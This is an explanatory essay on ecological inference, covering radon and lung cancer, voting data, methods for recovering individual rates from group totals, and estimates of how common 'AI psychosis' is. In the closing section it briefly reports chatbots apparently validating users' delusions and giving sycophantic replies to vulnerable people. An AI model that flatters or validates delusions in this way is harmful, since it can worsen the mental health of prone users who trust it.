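When relationships are linear, group data can do better than a survey. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on distress, that a fifth of the people in every region have insomnia, and that 10% of people with insomnia are distressed, compared with 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that 40% of people with insomnia use chatbots, compared with 20% of others. In a survey, 6.7% of users and 5.8% of non-users would be distressed, which might suggest harm. A comparison of regions would correctly show no effect, because 6% of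 people in every region are distressed regardless of how many use chatbots. Wakefield shows more generally that confounding that operates only within areas does not bias the group comparison if the effects of the causes add together, but can if they multiply. The advantage also depends on insomnia being equally common in every region, which group data alone cannot confirm.

### Mismeasured exposure

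People do not always know whether they have used AI, because some forget and others don't count the summary at the top of a search page. In a survey of individuals, random mistakes like these usually make an effect look smaller, because some users are counted as non-users and some non-users as users. In group data, the same mistakes can make the effect look larger.

Suppose that 80% of chatbot users report using one and 90% of non-users correctly report that they don't. In two regions, 30% and 60% of people actually use chatbots. The distress rate is 4% among non-users, and use raises it by 2 points, so the regional distress rates are 4.6% and 5.2%. The reported shares of users are 31% and 52%. Misreporting doesn't change the distress rates, but it narrows the gap in use from 30 points to 21, so the slope across regions is 0.6 / 0.21 = 2.9 points. If a survey pooled the same people, the difference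 in distress between reported users and reported non-users would be only 1.4 points.

Webster's general rule is that the group-level slope equals the true slope divided by s + t − 1, where s is the proportion of exposed people recorded correctly and t is the proportion of unexposed people recorded correctly. Here s + t − 1 is 0.7. The rule holds only if recording errors are equally common in every group and unrelated to illness. If residents of one city are better at recognising AI inside other products, for example, recorded use will differ between cities even where real use does not. Ordinary random noise in a continuous measure, such as hours per day, instead flattens the slope in group data, as it does in individual data. Anyone who claims that poor measurement must have hidden or invented a harm therefore has to specify the kind of error.

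### Radon and lung cancer

The best-known dispute over such a reversal is about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. Underground miners who breathed high levels of it had more lung cancer. Regulators extend that finding to homes using the linear no-threshold theory, which says that risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, tested the theory in *Test of the linear-no threshold theory of radiation carcinogenesis* (1995) by comparing average radon levels in homes with lung cancer death rates in 1,601 US counties. Counties with more radon had lower death rates. The slope differed from the theory's prediction by about 20 standard deviations, which chance could not explain.

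Studies of individuals found the opposite. These were case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Researchers measured radon in the homes where each person had lived. *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer* (2005) pooled 13 such studies from nine European countries, with 7,148 patients and 14,208 controls. Risk rose by 8.4% for every 100 becquerels per cubic metre of measured radon, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 15.8%. Correcting for random error in the measurements raised the estimate to 16%. *Residential radon and risk of lung cancer* (2005), which pooled seven North American studies, found 11% higher odds at 100 becquerels, with an interval from no increase to 28%. *Risk of lung cancer and residential radon in China*, which pooled two studies, found 33%.

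Smoking was an obvious possible explanation. In the European analysis, a smoker's estimated risk of lung cancer was about 25 times a lifelong non-smoker's. With no radon, 10% of smokers and 0.4% of non-smokers would develop the disease by age 75 if nothing else killed them first; at 100 becquerels, the figures are 12% and 0.5%. A county with no radon and 40% smokers would therefore have the same average risk, 4.2%, as a county with 100 becquerels and about 32% smokers. If less than that share of the second county smoked, radon would look protective. Radon's effect also differs between the groups, since 100 becquerels add 2 percentage points to a smoker's risk and 0.1 to a non-smoker's.

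Cohen had anticipated the objection and found that correcting for smoking made little difference. He also found that 54 socioeconomic factors, together with geography, altitude and climate, explained only a small part of the discrepancy. He knew that rural people smoke less and have more radon in their homes, but calculated that the effect was trivial. According to *Residential Radon Exposure and Lung Cancer Risk* (Heath, Bond and colleagues, 2004), he also argued that he was testing a theory and not estimating anyone's risk, so the usual warnings about grouped data did not apply.

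This argument has some merit. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, and counties are otherwise alike, then average risk must rise with average dose across counties, and a falling line refutes the theory. But the data could refute only the combination of the theory and the assumption that counties were comparable after Cohen's corrections. Nobody had counted smokers county by county, so he estimated their numbers from state figures, adjusted for characteristics such as how urban a county was.

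Puskin (2003), in *Smoking as a Confounder in Ecologic Correlations of Cancer Mortality Rates*, found a way to test those estimates without better data on smoking. Smoking causes cancers of the mouth and larynx, but inhaled radon delivers very little radiation there. If radon protected the lungs, mouth cancer should not fall as radon rises. If high-radon counties simply had fewer smokers, it should fall about as steeply as lung cancer. Puskin, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, used Cohen's own radon measurements and death rates from 1970 to 1994 for white residents of 1,585 counties. The table gives the percentage change in deaths for each additional 37 becquerels, before and after an adjustment for Cohen's smoking estimates:

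| Cancer | Men | Men, adjusted | Women | Women, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | −8.7 | −6.1 | −9.3 | −7.8 |
| Mouth and throat | −10.2 | −8.7 | −11.3 | −10.8 |
| Larynx | −8.5 | −6.8 | −14.1 | −12.6 |
| Oesophagus | −4.1 | −4.4 | −7.9 | −6.7 |

Cancers of the bladder and pancreas, which smoking increases only moderately, declined less steeply. Cancers of the colon, breast and prostate, which are not linked to smoking, showed no significant decline. The strongest evidence against Cohen's case is in the adjusted columns, where adjusting for smoking barely changed the decline in mouth cancer. It should have removed most of that decline, so Cohen's estimates cannot have captured how much people in each county had smoked. Puskin points to Utah, where the large Mormon population smokes little and radon is high, and to Louisiana, where radon is very low and smoking-related cancers are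 exceptionally common.

Cohen had looked at other cancers in 1993 and found no consistent pattern. Puskin attributes that to Cohen leaving out counties with no recorded deaths from the rarer cancers, which biased the slopes. Cohen also replied that low doses of radiation might stimulate the body's defences against cancer in organs that radon does not reach. Puskin and two colleagues called this biologically implausible. The defence would also have to be oddly selective, protecting strongly against the cancers that smoking causes but not against cancers of the colon, breast and prostate. Oesophageal cancer in men is the weak point in Puskin's pattern, because it is strongly linked to smoking but fell only half as steeply as lung cancer as radon rose. He suggests that another cause of this cancer may be more common where radon is high.

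Heath and colleagues reanalyzed Cohen's data and found that smoking fell as radon rose, much as lung cancer did. After they adjusted for smoking, most of the remaining decline in lung cancer occurred among counties below about 50 becquerels, which tend to be urban. They concluded that the county data could not establish even the direction of radon's effect at low doses, and said they would have had the same concern if the data had shown harm.

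Cohen still has defenders. *Epidemiology Without Biology* holds that he successfully rebutted all his critics, and objects that the European analysis assumed a linear relation. But that assumption cannot explain why risk rose, because a linear relation can also slope downward. The European result also held among people whose homes were below 200 becquerels, a range that covers nearly all of Cohen's counties. Studies of individuals can also be confounded, but the European researchers had each person's smoking history, which the county data lacked.

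Puskin's test would be easy to run on county data about chatbot use. A researcher could correlate counties' chatbot use in 2026 with their rates of distress in 2019, when hardly anyone talked to chatbots. Something other than chatbots would have to explain any correlation. If it were as strong as the correlation with distress in 2026, the 2026 correlation would be no evidence that chatbots affect distress.

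*Evaluating county-level lung cancer incidence from environmental radiation exposure*, a more recent American analysis, again found slightly less lung cancer in counties with more radon, and gave the ecological fallacy as one possible reason. Grouping can also obscure a strong effect. In *A Look at the Grouping Effect on Population-level Risk Assessment*, Chen and Moir (2013) used public statistics to compare lung cancer rates across Canada's provinces and territories, and found that a researcher working at that level could overlook or misread even the effect of smoking.

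## Methods for recovering individual rates from group totals

Political scientists have the same gap in their data at every election. They know how many people of each race live in a precinct and how many votes each candidate won there, but they don't know who voted for whom, because ballots are secret. American courts need estimates of how each race votes because cases under the Voting Rights Act can depend on them. Since the 1950s, statisticians have proposed dozens of methods for making these estimates, and anyone with county figures on chatbot use and distress could apply them. We can test each method on the two invented regions by comparing its estimates with the true rates.

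### Two unknowns in every region

Nearly all of these methods start from a piece of exact arithmetic, the accounting identity. A region's rate of distress equals the users' rate times the users' share of the population, plus the non-users' rate times the non-users' share:

T = x · u + (1 − x) · v

- T is the region's rate of distress, and x is the share of residents who use a chatbot.
- u is the rate among users, and v is the rate among non-users.

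For Region A this gives 8.6% = 0.3u + 0.7v. For Region B it gives 5.2% = 0.6u + 0.4v, where u and v may differ from their values in Region A. Cho and Manski (2008) point out in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* that more regions do not help, because each one adds one equation and two unknowns. With 3,000 counties, there are 3,000 equations for 6,000 unknown rates. Anyone who wants a single answer has to add an assumption, and the answer depends on which one they add.

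### Duncan and Davis's bounds

In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis asked what could be learned from the totals without any assumptions. Region A has 86 distressed residents per 1,000. If all of them were among the 300 users, the users' rate would be 28.7%, and if none were, it would be 0%. By the same reasoning, the non-users' rate lies between 0% and 12.3%. Because the total is fixed, a higher rate among users means a lower rate among non-users, so the users' rate minus the non-users' rate can be anything from −12.3 to +28.7 points. In Region B it can be anything from −13.0 to +8.7 points.

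Bounds can be much tighter than this. Cho and Manski reproduce Duncan and Davis's example from Chicago in 1940, where 33,674 of 409,853 employed women were domestic servants and 27,601 were nonwhite. Even if every nonwhite woman had been a servant, at least 6,073 of the servants must have been white, so between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women were in domestic service. For nonwhite women, a much smaller group, the bounds ran from 0% to 100%.

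For chatbots and severe distress, bounds will rarely be informative. The lower bound for users is zero unless distress is more common than non-use, which in Region A would require more than 91.4% of residents to use a chatbot. Bounds also can never show which group has the higher rate in a region that contains both users and non-users, because the identity always holds if the two rates are equal. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, extends the method to quantities that aren't yes-or-no, which would include the fraction of the day a person spends with a chatbot. He proposes the width of the resulting interval as an "ecological fallacy index", which a researcher could calculate before drawing any conclusion from a map.

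### Goodman's regression and the neighbourhood model

Leo Goodman's regression, also from 1953, assumes what he called constancy, meaning that the rate of distress among users is the same in every region, as is the rate among non-users. The two regions then share one u and one v, so the two equations have a single solution, 0.7% for users and 12.0% for non-users. These rates are the two ends of the line in the previous section.

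The assumption of constant rates fails here because the true rate among users is 10% in Region A and 6% in Region B. Rates may vary somewhat without biasing the estimates if the variation is unrelated to the share of users, but here the rates among users and non-users are both lower where use is higher. Goodman's estimates also fall within Duncan and Davis's bounds for both regions, so checking them against the bounds would not reveal the error. Cho and Manski quote Goodman's own view that regression on group data could support conclusions about individuals only "in very special circumstances".

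The neighbourhood model, which the statistician David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, instead assumes that people in the same place have the same rate whichever group they belong to. Suppose that a precinct has 500 voters, of whom 100 are Hispanic, and a Hispanic candidate wins 90 votes. The model attributes a fifth of those votes, 18, to Hispanic voters. In the chatbot example, it applies the regional rate of 8.6% to Region A's 300 users and 5.2% to Region B's 600 users, which makes 57 distressed users out of 900.

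For both regions together, the three methods compare with the truth as follows:

| | Users | Non-users | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 7.3% | 6.5% | +0.8 |
| Bounds | 0% to 15.3% | 0% to 12.5% | −12.5 to +15.3 |
| Goodman's regression | 0.7% | 12.0% | −11.3 |
| Neighbourhood model | 6.3% | 7.4% | −1.0 |

The neighbourhood model comes closest, but it is useless as evidence about chatbots because it assumes that users and their neighbours are equally distressed, which is the point in dispute. Its gap of −1.0 points comes entirely from two-thirds of the users living in Region B. According to Cho and Manski, Freedman and colleagues meant the model to show that a different assumption, applied to the same totals, leads to a different answer, not to be a serious way to learn about individuals.

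### King's method and its critics

Gary King's 1997 method combines the bounds with Goodman's regression. On a graph with the users' rate on one axis and the non-users' rate on the other, the accounting identity confines each region to a straight line. Region A's line runs from 0% for users and 12.3% for non-users to 28.7% for users and 0% for non-users. King lets the true rates differ between regions, but assumes they follow a bell-shaped distribution around a common centre, cut off at 0% and 100%. He estimates that distribution from all the lines, then uses it to estimate where each region probably lies on its line. Unlike Goodman's regression, this gives an estimate for every region, and it keeps each estimate within the region's bounds.

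Two regions are too few to fit the distribution, which has five parameters. Suppose a researcher has several hundred counties, half of them identical to Region A and half to Region B. All the lines then cross at one point, 0.7% for users and 12.0% for non-users, and the best-fitting distribution is concentrated there. King's method would therefore give the same answer as Goodman's. It allows rates to vary, but assumes they don't vary with the share of users, and in this example they do.

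King's defence, quoted by Cho and Manski, is that officials draw most areas for administrative convenience and so group broadly similar people. Rates in different areas should therefore cluster around a single value, even if they are not constant. In a 1998 review reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), Freedman and three colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew the true values. They found that King's estimates were far from those values and similar to those of ordinary ecological regression, while the neighbourhood model did better. King welcomed the critique in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) but objected to several parts of it. The critics replied that year, in an article reprinted as *Rejoinder to King* (2009), that the method works if its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostics do not distinguish when it works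 from when it fails.

The point about diagnostics matters more than the poor results, because researchers can use a method that sometimes fails as long as they can tell when it has. With chatbots, there are usually no known individual rates to check the estimates against.

King later helped develop a more cautious approach in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018). It allows for a contextual effect by letting each group's rate rise or fall in a straight line as the group's share of the population changes. The two groups' lines have four coefficients in total, and regional totals can fix only three, however many regions there are. Jiang and colleagues therefore use Duncan and Davis's bounds to limit the fourth, and report a range. They collected 459 datasets with known answers. In those that passed their screening rules, the range was on average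 about 45% narrower than the original bounds and contained the true answer more than 97% of the time.

A simple version of this idea also narrows the bounds for Regions A and B. If the gap between users and non-users is the same in both regions, it must fall within both sets of bounds, so it lies between −12.3 and +8.7 points. That range contains the true within-region gap of +2 points, but it doesn't show whether users are better or worse off.

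### Coarsening at random

More than twenty groups of authors have proposed methods or adjustments since King's book. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, argue that most of this work neglected confounding. They show that Goodman's regression, King's method and several later methods are all forms of linear regression. They also show that Goodman's and King's methods need the same condition, which they call "coarsening completely at random" (coarsening means replacing individual records with averages). Under this condition, the expected rates among users and among non-users do not depend on a region's share of users or its population.

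In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) then weaken the condition to coarsening at random, which need only hold among regions with the same covariates, such as income or age structure. They also give a stricter version that is easier to judge because it concerns individuals. Under this version, once we know whether someone uses a chatbot and the measured characteristics of her county, learning which county she lives in should not change our estimate of her risk of distress.

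Four regions are enough to show how covariates help. Suppose Region A lost its main employer and Region B kept its own. Region G also lost its employer, has the same underlying rates as Region A, and 50% of its residents use a chatbot, so 9.0% are distressed. Region H kept its employer, has Region B's underlying rates and 40% use, so 4.8% are distressed. Goodman's regression on all four regions gives a gap of −6.0 points. Comparing only regions in the same economic position gives the right answer twice:

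- From A to G, distress rises by 0.4 points as use rises by 0.2, a slope of +2.
- From H to B, distress again rises by 0.4 points as use rises by 0.2.

Kuriwaki and McCartan compare their condition to ignorability in causal inference. In a drug trial, each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another with the placebo, but researchers observe only one of them. Random assignment makes the treatment unrelated to this pair of outcomes, as ignorability requires, so researchers can estimate the drug's effect by comparing the groups' average outcomes. In ecological inference, a region's two unknown rates correspond to the pair of outcomes, and its share of users corresponds to the treatment. Chatbot use is not randomly assigned to counties, so researchers must argue, as in any observational study, that the covariates capture whatever links use to the underlying rates.

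The two problems are mathematically alike, but a trial estimates the drug's effect on patients, whereas ecological inference, when it succeeds, estimates how often distress occurs among people who use chatbots and among people who do not. Even if coarsening at random holds, users might be more distressed for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### The doubly robust estimator

If coarsening at random holds, the accounting identity fixes much of the form of the regression. A region's expected rate must be

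E(T) = f(Z) · x + h(Z) · (1 − x)

where Z stands for the region's covariates, and f and h are the expected rates among users and non-users in a region with those covariates. The share of users always enters in a straight line. Only the shapes of f and h are unknown, and income, for example, might matter a great deal among poor counties and hardly at all among rich ones.

McCartan and Kuriwaki estimate the rate of distress among users in two steps. First, they fit a flexible regression, use it to predict distress in each region as if everyone there used a chatbot, and average the predictions, giving more weight to regions with more users. Second, they correct this average with a weighted sum of the regression's errors. The weights in this correction work like propensity scores in causal inference, which adjust for some kinds of people being more likely than others to receive a treatment. The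 estimator is "doubly robust" because it converges on the right answer if either the regression or the weights are correct. Neither step can correct for an unmeasured confounder.

Controlling for covariates can also remove variation that the method needs. The share of users must vary among regions that are otherwise alike, a requirement known as positivity. If every region that lost its employer had exactly 30% use, there would be no differences in use to compare among those regions. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of slavery and the 1968 vote for George Wallace. Controlling for the proportion of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 would make coarsening at random more believable, but that proportion predicts the Black share of the population so well that little variation in that share would remain.

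This problem is acute for county figures on AI use. Microsoft's estimates for counties with few observed users rest largely on characteristics such as age structure. A careful researcher would control for these characteristics first, which would remove much of the variation in the estimates.

No region consists entirely of chatbot users. Even in metropolitan counties, only about a third of working-age people use AI, so estimating the rate among users means extrapolating to a region where everyone does. Kuriwaki and McCartan use simulated precincts to show how this can go wrong. In the first 20 precincts, the true rate for a group was about 51%, and Goodman's regression and King's method both came within half a point. Then one more precinct was added, where the group made up 90% of residents and behaved differently. The true rate rose to only 53%, but the regression estimate was off by more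 than 40 points, and King's method did not do much better. Adding a covariate that identified the unusual precinct brought the regression estimate back to 51%.

### Tests against known answers

In North Carolina, the public voter file records each person's race and party registration. Kuriwaki and McCartan reduced the records of 5.1 million voters to totals for 2,465 precincts, ran four methods on the totals, and compared the results with the truth. One was a count model, which treats the number of people in each party as random draws and can handle several parties at once. The doubly robust estimator also used precinct data on education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university. The table gives the percentage of each group registered as Democrats:

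| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 19.5% | 73.8% | 33.2% |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 8.1% |
| King's method | 13.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Count model | 17.8% | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Doubly robust, with covariates | 17.6% | 84.2% | 28.7% |

All four methods overstated racial polarisation. The true difference between Black and white voters was 54 points, and the estimates ran from 66 to 72. They were too high mainly because Black voters in mostly Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters in mixed ones, and the mostly Black precincts have the most influence on the fitted line. Covariates hardly improved the estimate of this difference. The doubly robust estimate was 67 points, about the same as Goodman's regression without covariates.

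The Hispanic column is closer to what a researcher would face with chatbots. Hispanic voters are 5% of the total, and no precinct is more than 27% Hispanic, so every method has to extrapolate a long way. From the same totals, Goodman's regression put their Democratic share at 8% and King's method put it at 86%. Covariates did help here, and the true share was within the margin of error of the resulting 28.7% estimate. But a researcher who did not already know the true share would have had four very different estimates and no sure way to choose among them.

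Kuriwaki and McCartan's other test is relevant to severe distress because it involves a rare behaviour. They used anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020, where 5.2% of people who voted for a major-party presidential candidate chose the opposite party for the House of Representatives. The methods tended to underestimate this ticket-splitting. A regression without covariates was off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, well over half the actual rate. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters supported the Republican candidate for the House. The fitted line gave estimates of 9% for Biden's voters and 102% for Donald Trump's.

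Most researchers can't check their estimates against the true answer, so Kuriwaki and McCartan also ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. To judge what strength is plausible, they leave out each observed covariate in turn and see how far the estimate could move. In North Carolina, leaving out any one covariate would shift the estimated racial difference by less than 10 points, so they remain confident that a large difference exists. For ticket-splitting, the estimate was about one point, and an ordinary confounder could change it substantially. Any realistic effect of chatbots on severe distress would probably also be a point or two, so a confounder could change that estimate just as easily.

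McCartan and Kuriwaki also devised a statistical test of coarsening at random, which checks whether distress changes in a straight line with the share of users when covariates are held fixed. They warn that the test has limited power and recommend the sensitivity analysis instead. Such a test could miss the problem in Regions A and B. Distress among users and among non-users falls by the same amount from A to B, so if other regions followed the same pattern, they would all lie on a straight line with a badly misleading slope.

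### Monotone ecological inference

A researcher who doubts that rates are constant may still be confident about the direction in which they vary. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) shows what the researcher can then infer, using the signs of two associations. One is the gap between different kinds of people in the same area, such as users and non-users in one county. The other is the contextual effect, the difference between people of the same kind who live in areas of different composition, such as non-users in high-use and low-use counties.

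Each association is responsible for the error of one of the older methods. Let g be the average covariance between use and distress among residents of the same area. Let c be the average covariance, among people of the same kind, between their distress and their area's share of users. Then

Goodman's gap − true gap = c / V_B

neighbourhood gap − true gap = −g / V_T

where V_B and V_T are the between-region and total variances of use from the previous section, and the true gap is the crude difference of +0.8 points. In the two regions, c is −0.00273 and g is +0.0045. Dividing by 0.0225 and 0.2475 gives errors of −12.1 and −1.8 points, which are exactly how far the two methods missed.

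Elzayn and colleagues call it contextual reinforcement when the two associations have the same sign or at least one is zero. The formulas then imply that one method's estimate is too high and the other's too low, so the true gap must lie between them. Researchers don't need to know the shared sign in advance, because they can infer it from which estimate is larger.

They applied this to Covid-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties at the end of 2021. Counties that voted more heavily for Trump in 2020 had lower vaccination rates, but the bounds allowed the Republican rate to be anywhere from 77.4 points below the Democratic rate to 52.8 points above it. (Democrats here include third-party voters.) The neighbourhood model estimated that the Republican rate was 5.5 points lower, while Goodman's regression estimated that it was 47.9 points lower.

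There is good reason to expect contextual reinforcement in this case. If Republicans are more wary of vaccines than Democrats in the same county, a county with more Republicans is more likely to elect leaders who oppose vaccine mandates, and its residents will meet more people who discourage vaccination. Both would lower vaccination among Democrats as well as Republicans. Elzayn and colleagues tested this by linking health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people. Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in similar counties, and members of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated where there were more Republicans.

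Assuming contextual reinforcement, Elzayn and colleagues estimate that between 61% and 81% of Democrats were vaccinated, compared with between 33% and 56% of Republicans. The gap is therefore between 5.5 and 47.9 percentage points. This range is wide, but it is 67% narrower than the bounds and excludes zero. The linked records came from patients who may not represent the country, so the researchers used those records only to determine the signs and estimated the size of the gap from the county data.

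### Would chatbot harm satisfy the condition?

The two regions violate contextual reinforcement because users are more distressed than non-users in the same region, but both groups are less distressed in Region B, where use is higher. A researcher who assumed the condition anyway would conclude that users are between 1.0 and 11.3 points less distressed than non-users, when they are 0.8 points more distressed.

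The alternative counts, in which users are better off by eight points within each region, do satisfy the condition. Their crude gap is −8.3 points, which lies inside the same interval. Both sets have the same totals, so the totals cannot show whether the assumption is safe.

For a harmful chatbot to satisfy the condition, people of either kind would also have to be worse off, on average, where chatbots are more common. Some harms could spread this way. Heavy users might withdraw from their friends, or a town might cut its counselling service because so many residents had turned to chatbots, leaving everyone else with a longer wait. But the contextual effect also includes everything else that differs between high-use and low-use places. If high-use counties are richer and their residents are therefore less distressed, the effect could easily be negative, as it is in Regions A and B. If they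 are younger and young adults are more anxious, it could be positive.

In the vaccination study, partisan attitudes divided neighbours and also shaped what each county did. For chatbot use, nothing links the two levels as clearly. The condition could also hold even if chatbots do no harm. If distress leads people to chatbots, distressed people will be more likely than their neighbours to use one, and places with more distress will have more users. The association would then be positive both within and between places, and the method would correctly show that users are more distressed.

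Even when the condition holds, a researcher may learn little beyond the direction of the gap. Elzayn and colleagues prove that Goodman's gap equals the neighbourhood gap multiplied by the magnification factor, which is the ratio of total to between-area variance. The factor was about 9 in the vaccination data. For AI use in metropolitan and rural areas it is about 62, so if Goodman's regression gave a gap of +10 points, the neighbourhood model would give +0.16. The researcher could then say only that distress is between 0.16 and 10 points more common among users.

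### Adding a sample of individuals

Wakefield concludes that only adding data on individuals can overcome the bias in group data without untestable assumptions. The linked records in the vaccination study did this modestly, by supporting an assumption. A sample of individuals can also fill in the missing cells directly, and the totals make it possible to do this cheaply.

Suppose that researchers interview 1,000 severely distressed residents of Region A, chosen at random, and ask only whether they use a chatbot every week. If 349 say yes, users make up 34.9% of distressed residents but 30% of all residents. The regional totals supply the rest:

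- Users' rate: 0.349 × 8.6% / 0.3 = 10.0%
- Non-users' rate: 0.651 × 8.6% / 0.7 = 8.0%

The estimated gap is +2.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2. Researchers would need to question about 11,600 residents in an ordinary survey to find 1,000 who are severely distressed.

A much smaller sample would expose the worst errors. If Goodman's estimates were right, only about 2% of Region A's distressed residents would be users, so researchers would expect to find one user among 50 distressed people, whereas the true rates predict 17. Distinguishing the true rates from the neighbourhood model takes the larger sample because their predictions are close: among 1,000 distressed residents, the model predicts 300 users and the true rates predict 349.

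*Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* notes that data linking individuals' exposures to their outcomes are often unavailable. This design requires only one new fact about each distressed person, which clinicians could collect by routinely asking patients about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. The sample must represent the people counted in the regional total. Clinic patients may not be representative if people who confide in a chatbot are slower to see a doctor, or if a chatbot persuades them to go. The interviewers must also define weekly use the same way as whoever measured the region's share of users.

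A good sample fills in the question marks in the two-region table and removes the bias that comes from grouping. The result is still an association between use and distress, which a shared cause such as insomnia could produce. *Simulating hierarchical data to assess the utility of ecological versus multilevel analyses* concludes from simulated data that when some individual-level confounders are unmeasured, analyses of group data suffer from both confounding and aggregation bias, while models that also use individual data suffer only from confounding.

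## Why a rare harm may not show in population figures

Sceptics of "AI psychosis" often point out that known cases are few relative to the number of people who use chatbots, and that national rates of mental illness have not jumped since chatbots appeared. Both observations put an upper limit on how much harm chatbots could be causing. That limit depends on how common psychosis would be without chatbots and how reliably cases are counted.

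### Masley's argument from base rates

In the spring of 2025, news articles reported that some users had come to believe ChatGPT was God. Andy Masley replied in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (2025) that a product with a billion users is bound to have such cases. Masley calls himself a critic of AI but thinks these stories are a bad criticism of it.

About one person in eight worldwide uses a chatbot each week. Some 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. A study that Masley cites found religious delusions in 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia and 15–22% of those with bipolar disorder, which comes to between 12 and 18 million people. Masley uses the higher figure, or 1 person in 444. If these people use chatbots as much as everyone else does, about 2.25 million weekly users were prone to religious delusions before they used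 one. He then assumes that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God, which is 1 in 100,000 users. To account for all 10,000, only 1 in 225 of the prone users would have to include a chatbot in a delusion.

People also form delusions about other popular products. Masley links to a video of a woman with a religious delusion about Monster Energy, which has sold some 22 billion cans. He thinks nobody would be surprised to learn that thousands of YouTube viewers believed God was speaking to them through its recommendations. He also disputes the order of events in the news stories. He argues that someone who starts asking a chatbot about mysticism or conspiracies has often already begun to fall ill, and would otherwise have found the same material through Google.

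*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, a billion chatbot users would have about 266,000 first episodes a year, or more than 700 a day, even if chatbots harmed nobody. Many of these people would have been talking to a chatbot in the weeks before they fell ill.

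Collections of cases cannot show by themselves that chatbots raise anyone's risk. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who reported harm to themselves or to someone they knew. The accounts often describe delusional beliefs, intensive use and a chatbot that seemed to validate the user, and four report a suicide. Researchers can use these accounts to decide what to look for, but not to calculate how common such harm is, because the accounts, like the chat logs sent to the Human Line Project, come from people who chose to come forward.

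Masley's further conclusion, that the reported delusions aren't worth worrying about, doesn't follow. The base rate shows that all 10,000 believers could have become delusional without chatbots, not that they did. If chatbots did cause 10,000 extra cases of psychosis a year among a billion users, the total would rise from 266,000 to 276,000, an increase of less than 4%. The 2.25 million prone users are also the people a sycophantic reply is most likely to hurt. If such replies made only 1% of them worse, 22,500 people would be harmed.

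His figure of 10,000 also leaves out people with delusions about other things, such as a man whom a chatbot has persuaded that his neighbours are spying on him. He claims that ChatGPT endorses wild ideas only after a user has pressed it at length, but a count of users is not evidence for or against a claim about what the model says.

### Alexander's survey

Masley based his figure of 10,000 on the tone of the headlines. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to measure a rate in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to answer. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said that they, a family member, a co-worker or one of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

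Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 family members and co-workers, so each was reporting on 150 people and the whole survey covered 623,400. Respondents described 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

That is his loose estimate. For a strict one, he read the respondents' descriptions, 66 of which were clear enough to classify. Six did not involve psychosis at all; some of these were about people who treated an AI as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 into four groups:

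- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had never been psychotic but had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had no known risk factor and had picked up strange ideas, but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.

The last group is a tenth of the 60, so Alexander put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 people a year.

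To test the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were named Michael. The survey put twins at 0.3% of people, against a true figure of 0.4%, and Michaels at 1.2%, against 1.3% in the United States. This supports his guess of 150 people per respondent. If respondents had only 75 people in mind, the survey would have put Michaels at about half their true rate. The test supports the psychosis rate less strongly, because people know which of their friends are named Michael but may not know which are delusional. Alexander accepts this, and describes his figure as the rate of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice. Respondents could also have overcounted, since someone who has heard of a dramatic case might count a distant acquaintance as a close friend but would have no reason to do so for someone named Michael.

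His readers are also more interested in AI than most people, but they are richer and better educated, and he guesses that these differences roughly cancel out. He offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and nobody else had attempted one at the time.

The strict estimate is less reliable because it depends on six people. Allowing for chance alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The strict rate would be too high if some respondents didn't know about a friend's earlier troubles, because Alexander would have counted those friends as having none. But he also excluded everyone with a risk factor, and if Olisaeloka and colleagues are right that chatbots harm people who are already vulnerable, some of those 19 belong in the count.

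### What a region's case count could show

Suppose health officials track new cases of psychosis in a region of 1.4 million people, about the population of the Central Denmark Region. They should expect 378 cases a year if the rate from Jongsma and colleagues is rounded to 27 per 100,000 and applied roughly to residents of all ages. If cases arise independently, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the expected number, or about 19. The count will then fall within 19 of 378 in two years out of three, and within 38 of it in 19 years out of 20.

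At Alexander's strict rate, chatbots would add 14 cases. The expected count would rise to 392, which is within the normal variation between years. Even if officials knew the background rate exactly and raised an alarm whenever the count passed 416, they would miss the increase about eight times in nine. In practice, they would have to estimate the background rate from earlier years, which also vary. They would need about 11,600 cases from before the change, and slightly more from after it, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 27 to 28 per 100,000. Each set would take 30 years to collect in this region.

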